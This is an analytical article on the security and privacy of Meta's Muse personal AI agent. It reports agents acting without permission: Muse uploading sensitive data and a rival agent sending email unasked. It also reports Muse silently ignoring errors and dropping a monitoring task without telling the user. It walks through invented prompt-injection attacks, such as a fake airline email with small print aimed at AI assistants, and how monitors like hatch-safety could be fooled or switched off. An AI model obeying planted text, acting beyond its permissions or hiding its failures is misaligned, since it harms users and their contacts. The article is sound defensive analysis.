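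An attacker who controls the agent can still try to trick the user into approving a request. The user decides based on the prompt and the agent's recent chat messages, and the attacker controls those messages. A message such as "The airline needs your passport details again, so you'll see a request in a moment" makes the prompt that follows look routine. The prompt will show the true destination, but a user who is expecting it may not check whether the address belongs to the airline.

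For this reason, the wording of prompts matters about as much as their route. "Send an email to Tom Reyes" is accurate, but it doesn't give the user enough information to judge the request if the harm is in the email's third paragraph. Showing the full text solves this problem for a short note but not for a ten-page attachment.

Users can prevent some prompts and some damage through the permissions they give at the start. They choose which services to connect and how much access to grant. For email, they can allow Muse only to read, or also to send. They can change the access later or disconnect the service. They can also tell Muse to forget things it has learned, and view an audit trail of what it has done and plans to do.

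Read-only access is the most useful of these limits, and it is strongest when the email provider enforces it. If Google issues a token that can't send mail, nobody can use it to send mail, even if Sentinel has a bug or an attacker takes over the VM. If the token can send mail and only Sentinel forbids it, the limit is only as reliable as Sentinel. Users can often tell which applies from the provider's sign-in page, which lists the permissions Muse requests.

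Disconnecting a service affects only what happens afterward. It can't recall a sent message or delete a file copied to someone else's computer. If a user suspects that an access token was stolen, it is also sensible to revoke Muse's access in the other service's own settings, because that service will then reject the token wherever it is used. The audit trail's record of past actions can't undo them either. Its list of planned actions could be more useful, because a user might notice a strange entry in time to stop it, but few people will read the list every day.

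### An invented example: a changed flight

In this invented example, Nadia has a flight from Chicago to Denver on Tuesday morning and a meeting there with a colleague, Tom, at two. She has let Muse read and send email, stored her airline password with it and set up Link. She tells it, "If my flight changes, get me on another one that arrives before one, and let Tom know." On Monday night, the airline emails her to say it has moved her flight to Tuesday evening.

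| Step | What Muse's controls check | What a planted instruction could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Muse reads the email | Nadia has granted read access. The connector removes passcodes and login links. | Reach the model, if the injection classifiers miss it |
| Muse logs in to the airline's site | The credential store fills in the password, and the agent doesn't see it | Use anything in the account that the site offers a logged-in customer |
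| Muse picks a new flight | Sentinel checks the destination, which is the real airline. It may ask before an important form. | Choose a bad flight, cancel the return leg or change the contact address |
| Muse pays an $84 fare difference | Nadia sees the merchant and the amount and has to approve. Link limits the card number if the airline has no saved card. | Get her to approve a payment to the wrong merchant |
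| Muse emails Tom | Nadia has to approve, unless an earlier permission covers the message | Add a false detail or a harmful link to a message that Tom trusts |

Now suppose an attacker knows about the trip and sends Nadia a second email that looks like the airline's. In the small print, the attacker tells AI assistants that passengers on this route must rebook through a partner site and should forward the new itinerary to everyone they are meeting, with a link to "updated travel documents".

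Muse reads this without asking because Nadia allowed it to read. If the model treats it as genuine, Muse opens the partner site. Loading a page is a minor request, which Sentinel may allow automatically or ask about, depending on what the program involved has read. The stored airline password is safe as long as the credential store fills it in only on the airline's real site. At the checkout, Nadia gets a prompt to approve an $84 payment to a company she has never heard of. This is her best chance to stop the attack, but she is expecting a charge of about that size and it is late in the evening. If she approves, the attacker gets $84 but can't charge her again with the same card number.

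The email to Tom may do more harm than the payment. It comes from Nadia's real address, concerns a meeting Tom expects to discuss and contains the attacker's link. Nadia sees a prompt with the correct recipient and a mostly correct message. The email doesn't violate her permissions, because she asked Muse to write to Tom about the change. Sentinel can verify the recipient, but detecting that the link doesn't belong would require an understanding of the task.

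The attacker could also have Muse cancel Nadia's return flight on the airline's own site, which involves no payment. The password, destination and account would all be correct, so she would get a prompt only if Sentinel recognised the form as high-risk. Vellum lists high-risk web forms among the actions that need confirmation, so Meta has considered this case, but someone has to decide in advance what a high-risk form looks like across millions of websites.

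### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta published a test for this kind of agent, the "Agents Rule of Two", on 31 October 2025, ten months before the launch (Willison, 2025, *New prompt injection papers*). Willison traces it to a rule that Google's Chrome team uses and to the "lethal trifecta", his name for combining private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out.

Meta's rule names three properties, as the summary *Agents Rule of Two* on the site Samsen Knowledge sets them out:

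- **A:** the agent processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes something or communicates externally.

An agent may have at most two of these three properties. If a task needs all three, a human has to approve what the agent does. Property C is broader than its counterpart in the trifecta, which concerned only data theft. Meta's rule also covers actions like cancelling Nadia's return flight, which changes her booking but leaks no secrets.

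Muse is designed to have all three properties, so Meta's own rule requires human approval. Muse requests approval for emails and purchases, the two clearest cases, and complies with the rule there as long as the user hasn't granted a standing exception.

The requests that Sentinel allows automatically are harder to judge. Taint tracking comes close to implementing the rule for individual programs. A clean tool that has read a web page but no personal data has properties A and C but not B, so it can proceed without approval. Once it reads the user's mail, it has all three, and Sentinel asks the user. Vellum's version of the trigger would also fit the rule, because a clean tool would have only B and C until it read a stranger's text and gained A.

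But the Rule of Two applies to agents, and the same agent controls all of Muse's tools. The model may have read both Nadia's mail and the attacker's small print a minute before it starts a clean tool. Each tool can satisfy the rule while the agent as a whole breaks it. Muse would comply more fully if Sentinel treated every command as tainted once the model had read both private and untrusted text, but that would mean many more prompts.

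Another way to comply is to split the job. One run of the model could read the airline's email with no access to any account and return only a flight number, a date and a time. A second run, which never sees the email, could then rebook the flight. An instruction hidden in the email's small print could not pass through those three short fields. Muse can start sub-agents, so it has the components this needs. The approach suits a flight change, where a developer can specify in advance which facts matter, much better than a request like "deal with my inbox", where the content of the messages determines what needs doing. If the first run is allowed to return free text, that text can include the hidden instruction.

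Nadia's rebooking fails the strict test when Muse changes the booking. At that point, Muse has read an outsider's email, has access to a private account, and is about to change something, but the payment prompt she can count on comes later. A prompt before any change to an existing booking would close that gap.

### Asking too often and too seldom

Under the Rule of Two, a person decides the hardest cases, so the rule works only if that person pays attention. Anthropic found that users of its agents approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them.

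The 93% approval rate doesn't show how many bad requests people let through, which is what matters for security. Most of an agent's requests are probably fine, so even a perfectly careful user would approve most of them. Anthropic's observation about declining attention is more worrying, though it comes from a different setting. Programmers approving commands know more about computers than most Muse users do, but "Pay $84 to this company" is much easier to understand than a line of shell code. Meta could get better evidence by measuring how often Muse users reject harmless test requests and dangerous ones.

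Rare attacks make the problem worse. Someone who gets 20 prompts a day sees more than 7,000 in a year. If one of them is malicious, the user has to notice it after thousands of harmless ones. A user who approves 93% of prompts and rejects the rest at random would have only a 7% chance of stopping that attack.

Fewer approval prompts would make each one more useful, and Anthropic and Meta have both tried to remove unnecessary ones. Anthropic added a mode to Claude Code that approves safer actions automatically, though Anthropic concedes that any defence based on probabilities will miss some cases. Meta's taint tracking serves the same purpose but uses a fixed rule, which makes it predictable. Meta still had to judge which requests count as low-risk.

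Users can also reduce the number of prompts by granting permission in advance. In ChatGPT, a user can allow one action, allow future low-risk actions in the same account or, for some personal accounts, always allow the actions that the connection supports. OpenAI doesn't offer the last option for actions that need extra safety review, and a saved approval doesn't override the connected service's own limits.

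The middle option seems the best default for an agent like Muse, since it keeps prompts for actions that people would regret. Users who see many prompts a day may be tempted to choose "Always allow", which removes the only check that doesn't depend on software. If Nadia had given Muse permission to email her colleagues freely, it would have sent Tom the attacker's link without anyone reviewing it first. She might have granted that permission months earlier and forgotten about it.

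Users also lose trust in a company when its agent asks for permission too rarely. UncoverAlpha notes that Instinct, a competing agent, drew criticism in the weeks before Muse's launch for sending an email on a user's behalf without asking. A Meta employee similarly complained that Muse had uploaded something without the employee's permission.

A standing permission is much safer if it is narrow. Link's card number, for example, works only for one merchant, one amount and a short time, and the payment system rejects everything else. A similar permission for email might let Muse write to Tom, about this trip, until Tuesday night. Software can enforce the recipient and the deadline exactly, but not the topic, because that depends on what the message means, and the attacker's link would arrive in an email about the trip.

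## Resisting instructions hidden in web pages and messages

Sentinel and the approval prompts limit what Muse can do after a planted instruction has misled it. Meta also tries to keep such instructions from working. It trains the model to resist them and runs a separate service, `hatch-safety`, that checks what the model reads and writes.

### Why a model confuses data with instructions

Programmers found a reliable fix for a similar problem in databases. A program can send a command separately from data such as a customer's name, so the database never runs the name as a command, even if the customer typed one. A language model receives instructions and data together in the same stream of text. The harness can mark which text comes from the user and which comes from a web page, and developers can train the model to give the user priority. But the model learns to follow the markers from training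 examples, and unusual wording can override that tendency.

Muse can't ignore every instruction it finds, because users often want it to follow them. For example, Nadia's airline may write "choose a new flight by 6 p.m.", and a smart thermostat's manual is mostly instructions. Whether Muse should act depends on what the user asked for and who wrote the text, but an attacker can write something relevant to the task and pose as a sender the user trusts.

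Obeying a hidden instruction does more harm in an agent than in a chatbot. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, describes a research assistant that answered a question about a drug correctly but added a link planted by an attacker. The link could do no harm until the person clicked it. Muse could open such a link itself, with the user's mail already in its working memory.

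### Training and hatch-safety

Sheasha writes that Meta trained the model to follow instructions through long tasks with "inherent awareness of prompt injection". Meta's April report mentions adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks and train the model to finish the user's task without obeying them. This protection applies to anything the model reads, including text that arrives through a connector Muse has just written. But the model learns from attacks its trainers could produce, so it may fail on a kind they missed.

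`hatch-safety` runs its own models and classifiers on the protected side of the VM. According to Sheasha, they inspect requests to the main model and its responses. A request includes whatever the agent has just read, so the service may detect a planted instruction before it reaches the model. A response can include the model's next tool call, so if the service misses the instruction, it might still detect the effect, such as an upload of private messages during a search for pushchairs.

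Checking an agent's actions as they happen is much better than checking them afterwards. Anthropic points out that once a planted instruction has made an agent send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

Meta runs the service outside the runtime cell because it expects the cell to process untrusted data. The agent has a shell and root access inside the cell, and Sheasha describes Muse as an agent that "edits itself". If the checks ran inside the cell, an attacker who got one instruction past them could have the agent switch them off. The Main Thread, a newsletter for software developers, applies the same reasoning to rules that a developer writes into the model's instructions, since the attacker's text appears alongside those rules and can lead the model to ignore them.

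The separation protects `hatch-safety` from tampering, but its classifiers still have to read the attacker's text to classify it, so the right wording can fool them too.

Making the classifiers stricter would catch more attacks but also block more ordinary work. Meta has seen this trade-off in its chatbot, Meta AI. On its own, the first Muse Spark refused 4.3% of harmless cybersecurity tasks for agents. With Meta AI's extra defences, the figure rose to 27.2% in one mode and 34.7% in the other, and Meta conceded that the defences may be too aggressive. Those defences target misuse by users, so the figures don't apply to prompt injection. But an injection classifier has to make equally hard distinctions, such as telling a genuine airline notice from a good fake when both are urgent, set a deadline and contain a link.

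### What Meta's tests found

Meta published prompt injection results for the first Muse Spark in April and for its successor in July, in the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). In every test, an innocent user gives the agent an ordinary task, and the testers put a malicious instruction in something the agent will read. The attack success rate is the share of attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wants.

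- **AgentDojo** is a public test with 97 tasks in areas such as banking and travel. Meta replaced its fixed attacks with a language model that sees how the agent responds and revises the attack.
- **Search-PI** is Meta's private test of web research. The agent holds a fictional user's personal details, which some of the attacks try to steal. The simple set has 120 pairs of tasks and attacks. The complex set has 30, with attacks by an outside company, Trajectory Labs.
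- **SWE-PI Agent** uses 50 programming tasks from widely used software projects. The attacker tries to steal a secret key that the testers left in the workspace.
- **ART** is a private test by the security company Gray Swan, which tries up to 100 strong attacks on each target.

The table gives the success rate for one attempt, followed by the rate at which at least one of 100 attempts succeeded for ART, or one of five for the other tests.

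| Test | Muse Spark, April | Muse Spark 1.1, July | Claude Opus, latest of the two reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 11.7%, 33.2% | 0.7%, 2.5% | 0.5%, 1.8% |
| Search-PI, simple | 22.2%, 64.1% | Not reported | 0.5%, 2.3% |
| Search-PI, complex | 77.3%, 90.0% | Not reported | 4.0%, 6.7% |
| SWE-PI Agent | Not reported | 24.2%, 68.2% | 1.5%, 8.3% |
| ART | 6.7%, 66.6% | 0.3%, 23.8% | 0.1%, 9.6% |

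The improvement on AgentDojo and ART is large, and Muse Spark 1.1 did better on both than the GPT and Gemini models Meta compared it with. Its result on the realistic version of the programming test is much worse. No attack succeeded in a simpler version with 294 cases. In the realistic version, the testers put the malicious instructions in project documentation, which programming agents normally consult and follow. Muse does something similar when it reads a service's documentation to write a connector.

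The most important gap is web research, which Meta left out of the July report. It produced the worst results in April and resembles Muse's usual work. Meta wrote the July report for a release to software developers, which explains the emphasis on programming, but nobody outside Meta can tell from it how far the 77.3% figure from April has fallen.

In the April report's complex web test, the agent completed 86.7% of the users' own tasks on the first attempt, even though most of the attacks succeeded. Someone whose agent has leaked their details may therefore get the answer they asked for, with no sign that anything went wrong.

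These rates don't measure how often attacks on Muse succeed. Meta tested the models without system-level defences such as `hatch-safety` and Sentinel, and Muse launched with a later model, Muse Spark 1.3. The real rates are probably lower. In July Meta called protection in the model "insufficient alone in agentic settings" and advised developers to add isolation, filters on outgoing traffic and strict lists of permitted tools. Muse has the first two, but a strict list is poorly suited to an agent that writes its own tools.

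In April, Meta described most of these tests as a baseline for the future because Meta AI could not yet act through users' connected accounts. Muse could do so less than five months later.

Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), published on 12 October, announced that a more capable model would soon power Muse, starting with subscribers. Pogorelec's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that Meta called the model its most aligned and promised a full report with more safety evaluations. Pogorelec's summary of the shorter model card covers cybersecurity, chemical and biological misuse, and loss of control, but gives no injection rates.

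Those rates matter more for Muse Wonder than they did for Muse Spark because Meta trained the new model to keep going and try other approaches when it meets an obstacle. That persistence is useful for a difficult insurance claim, but a misled model could apply it to an attacker's goal.

### Attackers who can practise

In April, Meta argued that the one-attempt rate was the most realistic for Meta AI because outsiders had no direct access to the model and so could not easily refine an attack. That argument no longer works, because Meta opened Muse Spark 1.1 to developers in July, and since September anyone in the US has been able to get a free Muse and test a malicious page on it before using it on other people. The rates for repeated attempts are now a better guide to what a serious attacker can do. Meta may catch some attackers while they practise, since a hundred failed injections on one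 account should look suspicious.

Research on other defences gives little reason for optimism. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks designed for each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Tests that use only fixed attacks are therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

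Results also vary widely between settings, even for one company's models. On ART, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, according to Anthropic. But VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that attacks on a Claude model that operates a computer's graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. VentureBeat also reports that in a test of Anthropic's browser agent across 129 environments, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards. Muse uses a browser too, so its good result on AgentDojo is weak evidence about how it handles web pages.

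### An invented example: 300 pages a day

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Muse reads 300 web pages and messages a day for one user, or about 110,000 a year, and that a small share of them contain instructions aimed at AI agents. If each hostile page or message independently has a probability *p* of misleading the model, the probability that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

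| Share of pages that are hostile | Hostile pages in a year | Chance of at least one success if 1 in 100 misleads the model | Chance if 1 in 1,000 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 11 | 10% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 110 | 67% | 10% |

In the table's lower row, a model that resists 99% of attacks probably still fails within a year. Even the table's best case, a 1% chance per user, would mean successful attacks on about 25,000 of 2.5 million daily users a year.

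Given a 0.3% success rate on one attempt, the formula predicts 26% after 100 independent attempts, close to the 23.8% in Gray Swan's July result.

`hatch-safety` could move Muse from the third column to the fourth if it caught nine in ten of the attacks that would mislead the model. That assumes the model and `hatch-safety` fail on different texts. An attacker who can practise will look for wording that gets past both. Every Muse user has much the same defences, so wording that works on one agent will probably work on many, and the failures could come all at once instead of being spread over a year.

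Missing a single planted instruction can also have lasting effects. Anthropic warns that if the instruction reaches an agent's memory, the agent reloads it every time it starts.

Meta therefore assumes that some attacks will succeed. Better training and classifiers reduce *p*, but the number of pages keeps growing as people give their agents more to do. The table shows the chance that an attacker misleads the model. The chance that the user loses anything is lower, because Sentinel and the surrogate tokens still limit what a misled Muse can do.

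### Restricting data instead of detecting attacks

Another approach is to design the agent so that a planted instruction has little effect even if no one detects it. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). If Nadia's agent used CaMeL, it would rebook her flight like this:

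1. One model sees only Nadia's request. It writes a short program that finds the airline's email, extracts the new departure time, books a flight that arrives before one and writes to Tom.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and supplies the departure time.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It records where each piece of data came from and checks a fixed policy before every tool call.

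The attacker's small print could make the second model report the wrong time. It could not add a step that forwards Nadia's itinerary to a stranger, no matter how many wordings the attacker tried, because the first model wrote the program without seeing the email.

CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence. That is a modest reduction in exchange for a guarantee, but AgentDojo's tasks are better defined than many real ones. Open-ended requests like "deal with my inbox" remain a problem because the first model has to plan the job before the system reads the messages. Someone also has to write the policies. CaMeL doesn't check facts either, so a false departure time could still lead it to book Nadia on the wrong flight.

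Detection suits Muse because it works on any task, but it will always miss some attacks. Data-flow restriction reliably stops some kinds of attack, but only in tasks with predictable steps. Meta already uses a limited form of it in Sentinel's taint tracking. Meta could restrict data flow further for routine jobs such as paying a bill or changing a flight, and rely on detection and approval prompts for the rest.

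If Meta gave the second model's work to Muse's sub-agents, the main agent would still have to treat their output as untrusted. Anthropic warns that a system may trust a sub-agent's report more than the web page behind it, because the report seems to come from inside the system. The system would then trust an attacker's text more because a sub-agent had summarized it.

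## What Meta can see inside a user's machine

The runtime cell, Sentinel and the injection classifiers protect users from outsiders and from their own agent's mistakes. They don't keep Meta out, because Meta wrote them and runs the server underneath. So when Meta calls Muse "private", the word could mean that strangers and other customers can't access a user's data, or that Meta itself can't.

A service can protect users' data from outsiders but not from its own employees, or the reverse. A Meta employee might open a customer's files out of curiosity even if no outsider ever gets in, and a malicious web page might expose chats that no employee has read. At launch, Meta promised that it would not look inside users' VMs, and said that a version it could not look inside would follow later in 2026.

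### What leaves the VM

Sheasha describes the VM as the "system of record" for everything a user puts into Muse, so the main copy of the user's data is stored there. Muse's apps and website connect directly to the VM. But Sheasha writes that Muse sends "limited data" out of the VM for inference and telemetry.

XenoSpectrum explains that inference, or running the language model, can happen outside the user's VM, on systems that Meta's users share. The VM that Adwankar examined had two virtual processors and far too little memory to run a large model like Muse Spark.

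How much data leaves the machine depends on the task. In the invented example of Nadia's changed flight, the harness has to send the model her request, the airline's email, some of what Muse remembers about her and the pages that list other flights. After a year of such jobs, Meta's model servers would have processed a good part of her mailbox, a few messages at a time. Encryption can protect the text on its way to the servers, but they have to decrypt it before the model can use it. Nadia's privacy then depends on how long the servers keep the text and who can read their logs.

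Telemetry is technical reporting about how software runs, such as crashes, errors and response times. It is mostly harmless, but an error report can include the command that failed, along with any file name in it, such as `divorce-lawyer-letter.pdf`. Careful engineers strip out such details before sending a report. If outsiders can decrypt a VM's outgoing traffic, they could test how well Meta does this by planting distinctive file names in the VM and searching the traffic for them.

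Muse's browser runs in another VM, so the pages it opens, including those inside a user's airline or shop account, are also outside the user's own machine.

Meta promises not to share conversations or VM data with its ad systems, but that promise doesn't clearly cover purchase reports from shops. Many shops report their customers' purchases to Meta to improve their advertising, and they could do the same with purchases made by Muse.

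### Training on conversations

In *Meta's new motto*, Fried (2026) reported for Axios that Muse lets Meta train its AI models on people's interactions by default, though users can turn this off. The default is the same in the European Union, according to Dobler (2026) in *Meta Muse startet in der EU, KI-Training ist aktiviert*, a German article with advice on switching it off.

The switch is easy to overlook because it is separate from Muse's other permissions. GeekRadar describes three decisions for EU users: what Muse may read, whether Meta may use their conversations to improve its models, and whether to approve a particular email or purchase. Someone who gives Muse read-only access to email and checks every approval prompt may still be contributing to training.

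Data still leaves the VM when training is turned off. The model has to read Nadia's email to rebook her flight, so the email goes to Meta's servers. The setting only limits what Meta may do with it afterwards. It is best to turn training off before connecting any accounts, because a company can't easily remove one person's messages from a model it has already trained.

Meta's launch announcement doesn't define "interactions". The term could cover only what the user types and what Muse replies, or it could also include everything else the harness sends to the model, such as emails and documents. The difference is large for an agent, because a one-line request can make it read 50 messages.

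The announcement also doesn't mention removing names or other personal details before training. Removing them would help only partly, because an email about a custody hearing in a small town can identify a family without naming anyone, and software that looks for names and phone numbers would probably miss it.

### Staff access

Meta's policies don't allow it to look inside users' VMs, but it technically could. David Singleton, vice-president of engineering for consumer products at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told Wired this, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026).

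As with any ordinary cloud VM, whoever controls the server can copy the data in Muse's VM. The server's kernel controls the VM's memory and can copy it, and an administrator with enough rights can copy its storage. Hiding the credentials from the agent doesn't hide them from someone in control of the server, because the credentials are in the same VM as the agent. Meta also writes the software in the VM and installs its updates, so it could add a program that copies data out.

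A company can enforce its policy by requiring two people to approve any access, recording each access where the person who made it can't delete the record, and dismissing employees who break the rules. These controls make casual snooping rare, but they operate inside the company, and users can't check them.

### How a Confidential VM works

Zuckerberg set a higher standard in his August manifesto. As Fried reports, he wrote that people should have a "fully private mode" for personal agents, in which no provider, including Meta, could see their information or give others access to it. Meta plans to offer this through the Confidential VM. Singleton told Wired that it would run in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that the processor seals off from the rest, and that users would manage the keys locally.

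Meta's announcement gives only this outline, but such systems usually work in three steps:

1. **The processor encrypts the VM's memory.** Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a post by a company that sells this technology, explains that the processor isolates the data it is working on and encrypts the main memory with a temporary key. The server can still start and stop the VM, but if it copies the memory, it gets only scrambled data.
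2. **The processor proves which software is running.** This is called attestation. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software that started in the VM and signs it with a key that traces back to the processor's manufacturer. The user's phone checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved versions.
3. **The phone releases the storage key.** If the check succeeds, the phone sends the key through an encrypted connection that ends inside the VM. The VM can then unlock the user's files. If Meta has changed the software, the fingerprint doesn't match and the phone should keep the key.

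The third step is necessary because the memory key disappears when the VM stops, while the user's files have to last for years. It also causes a problem because Muse is supposed to work while its owner sleeps. A running VM can keep the storage key in its encrypted memory. But if Meta replaces the VM overnight to install an update, the new one needs the key again, and the phone may be off. Nadia's Monday-night rebooking would then wait until morning.

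If the only key is on Nadia's phone and she loses the phone, she also loses access to her files. Meta could keep a spare key, but then it could read the files too. A printed recovery code or a second device would let her recover them without giving Meta access, though many people lose those too.

### What it would leave exposed

The biggest gap is the text sent to the model. Encrypting the whole VM protects only what is inside it, and Muse's model can run elsewhere. Unless Meta also runs the model in protected hardware, its servers will keep receiving readable emails and documents with each task. Meta says the Confidential VM will cover conversations with Muse, but that will be fully true only if the protection includes the model's servers.

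| Data | Ordinary Muse VM | Confidential VM |
|---|---|---|
| Stored files, memories and credentials | Meta could read them, but its policy forbids this | Meta can't read them if the hardware and the key handling work |
| Text sent to the model | Reaches Meta's model servers in readable form | No change unless the model also runs in protected hardware |
| Pages open in the browser | In another VM that Meta runs | Depends on whether Meta protects that VM too |
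| Telemetry | Goes to Meta | Probably still goes to Meta |
| Emails sent and purchases made | Visible to the recipient or shop | No change |

Meta would still see when a VM is busy, how much data it sends and probably which addresses it contacts. Regular connections to a clinic's website reveal something about the user even if nobody can read the pages.

Attestation proves that a particular program is running, but that program may still have a flaw that sends data to the wrong place. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that attestation can't guarantee that a system has no vulnerabilities or backdoors. The paper lists open-source firmware, published technical documentation and outside audits as ways to reduce the need for trust, but notes that companies have to pay for these without a clear return.

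Researchers have also repeatedly found ways around the hardware protections in such processors, and some of their attacks require physical access to the server. Most cloud customers can treat physical attacks as unlikely, but these attacks matter more when the protections are meant to keep out the company that owns the data center.

Meta also writes the phone app that checks the fingerprint and holds the key. A malicious version could send the key to Meta. The risk is greater on the web, where a site can briefly send different code to a single visitor, than in an app store, where researchers can download the same version as everyone else.

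A Confidential VM also wouldn't reduce the risk of prompt injection, because the agent has to read the decrypted data to do its job.

### The WhatsApp precedent

Meta has already built something similar for WhatsApp, which encrypts messages so that Meta can't read them. That encryption made it hard to offer AI summaries, so Meta built Private Processing, which sends the messages to a model in a trusted execution environment (TEE). Meta says in its white paper on the system that attestation lets others verify a TEE's identity and integrity, and that unauthorised parties can't add, remove or change code running inside it.

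In January 2025 Meta hired the security company NCC Group (2025) to assess the summaries. NCC Group's report describes the roles of two outside companies. Cloudflare keeps a log of the signed software images that Meta uses in the TEE, along with fingerprints of the prompts Meta gives the model. Fastly relays users' requests to hide where they come from. If phones accept only software in the log, Meta can't secretly give one person a version that copies their messages, because it would have to publish that version's fingerprint where researchers could notice it.

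Meta later went further with Incognito Chat, a private mode for its chatbot. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* reports that the model runs in a TEE, which Muse would also need to close its largest gap. The article praises the design but calls its verifiable transparency "still partial", and says this privacy makes personalised advertising and human safety review harder. Human review matters for Muse too, because the same privacy would also protect an attacker preparing a VM escape.

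This is good evidence that Meta can build such a system and is willing to let outsiders examine it. But Muse is a much harder case. Private Processing can summarise a batch of messages and then delete them, while Muse has to keep its files and passwords for years, run programs that nobody has reviewed and stay connected to the internet. A relay like Fastly's also can't hide that a request is Nadia's when it comes from her own VM and logs in to her mailbox.

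### Relying on the policy until then

Fried was still calling the option "soon-to-be-available" on 25 September, and Meta appears not to have released it by the EU launch on 7 December. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg saying that it is "for those who want it", so users will probably have to opt in. In its launch announcement, Meta didn't give a price or say whether the free tier will include the option.

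For now, users have only the policy to rely on. They have some reason to accept it. Most people already leave years of mail with a provider that could read it. Public promises also have some legal force, since the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers. Meta's business plan for Muse also depends less on users' data than Facebook's does. Zuckerberg expects to profit from a small fee on transactions, which gives Meta a reason to keep people comfortable enough to connect their accounts. But that plan is new, and if the fees bring in less than Meta hopes, it may reconsider how it uses the data it has.

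Meta's privacy history is the main argument on the other side. IT168's *Meta推出个人AI代理Muse* (2026) notes that Facebook, as the company was then called, settled an FTC case in 2011 over making private information public without users' consent. In 2019 it paid a record $5 billion penalty, about 7% of that year's revenue, for further privacy violations. The same year, the public learned that it had stored millions of users' passwords unencrypted. Fortune (2026) also cites Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that improperly obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users.

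The passwords are the closest parallel to Muse. Storing them unencrypted let employees read them, whether or not anyone intended it. A policy against looking inside VMs does little to protect against a mistake like that. Encryption with a key that Meta doesn't have would make many such mistakes harmless.

Other people can also use the access Meta keeps for itself. A court can order a company to hand over data it can read. An intruder who escapes from one VM and takes over the server's kernel can read the other VMs on that server, just as Meta could. A working Confidential VM would therefore improve protection from both Meta and outsiders.

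Tate Jarrow, a cybersecurity consultant quoted by ABC News, would not trust Meta with this much access to personal information. His caution makes sense for someone with a confidential source, a court case or a medical history to protect, but most people don't need to be that strict about shopping and restaurant bookings. A user who accepts the policy can still turn off training and leave the most sensitive accounts unconnected.

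*Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) warns that Muse's memory can include information about people who don't use it, such as its users' friends, family and contacts, and that they have no way to opt out. If Tom writes to Nadia, a Muse user, about his divorce, Muse may read the message, remember it and send it to Meta's model, and Nadia's training setting applies.

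## What employees testing Muse reported in launch week

Meta employees tested Muse before its public release and posted about the results inside the company. Paul saw some of these posts, which are not public, and described them in the Reuters story on launch day, 8 September 2026. The news site Implicator also published an account of the tests, but it retells the Reuters story, so it isn't independent confirmation.

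Paul quotes a few phrases from the posts about travel and tickets, but none from the post about exposed iCloud photos, the most important one for security. The description of an agent "routing around guardrails" may therefore be Reuters' wording rather than the employee's. Meta did not immediately comment on the incidents, although Vishal Shah defended the launch in general terms in the same story.

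Some of the posts dated from launch week. Meta released Muse on a Tuesday, so it had at most two or three days to act on them, and Reuters doesn't report whether it did. The employees may also have had a different version from the public. *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) reports that a Meta spokesperson gave this explanation in November, when employees' later complaints about Muse became public. The spokesperson added that Meta runs such tests to get feedback and improve its privacy safeguards.

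### Two versions of the Reuters story

Reuters published at least two versions of the story, which leave some doubt about how many security failures it described. In what appears to be the earlier version, Paul sums up the posts in one sentence, writing that employees had reported Muse arranging vacation logistics, "disconnecting without explanation and uploading sensitive information without permission". The Jerusalem Post's *Zuckerberg launches 'personal superintelligence' plan, Muse agent* is a fuller version, published in the early evening New York time. Its summary sentence says only that employees reported "mixed results" and does not mention the upload.

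The upload mentioned in the summary sentence is probably the iCloud incident. The sentence's other two items match posts that Paul later describes, about a honeymoon and repeated logouts, and the iCloud photos are the only described incident that fits the upload. If so, Reuters described one security failure rather than two. But an editor may have cut a separate incident for space.

Reuters probably left out other security complaints. Both versions say employees "flagged serious security flaws", in the plural, and give the iCloud photos as an example.

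### Reliability failures and a honeymoon

The complaints about tickets and logouts concern reliability, meaning the agent failed to do what its user wanted. An agent is insecure if it lets someone reach data or accounts they shouldn't, or if it goes beyond what the user allowed.

One employee asked Muse to watch for tickets and other items that sell out quickly. Muse stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes, ignored other errors without telling the employee, and at times "disabled monitoring" for no apparent reason. The employee wrote that Muse had "many failure modes that made it unreliable".

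The monitoring here was the watch on ticket sales, not Sentinel or any other safety check. The two are easy to confuse because the fuller version of the Reuters story, a few paragraphs earlier, describes a separate agent that "monitors planned actions" and sometimes prompts Muse to seek authorization. That agent is Sentinel, though the description is slightly imprecise because Sentinel sends its approval prompts directly to the user. No employee in the story reported that Sentinel had switched itself off.

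Reuters gives no cause for the ticket failures. Either a time limit on browser sessions or a website that blocks automated visitors would explain a stop after 15 minutes. Many sites don't want agents competing for scarce goods. Axios notes that Resy, a restaurant booking service, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use agents. On a site like that, the user would miss a table if the agent stopped watching early, but letting it reload the page all night could get their account deleted.

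The silent errors are worse than the early stop. If Muse had reported that the page no longer loaded, the employee could have taken over. A user who isn't told will keep believing that the agent is watching. This is mostly an annoyance with concert tickets, but people will also ask an agent to watch for a fraud alert from their bank.

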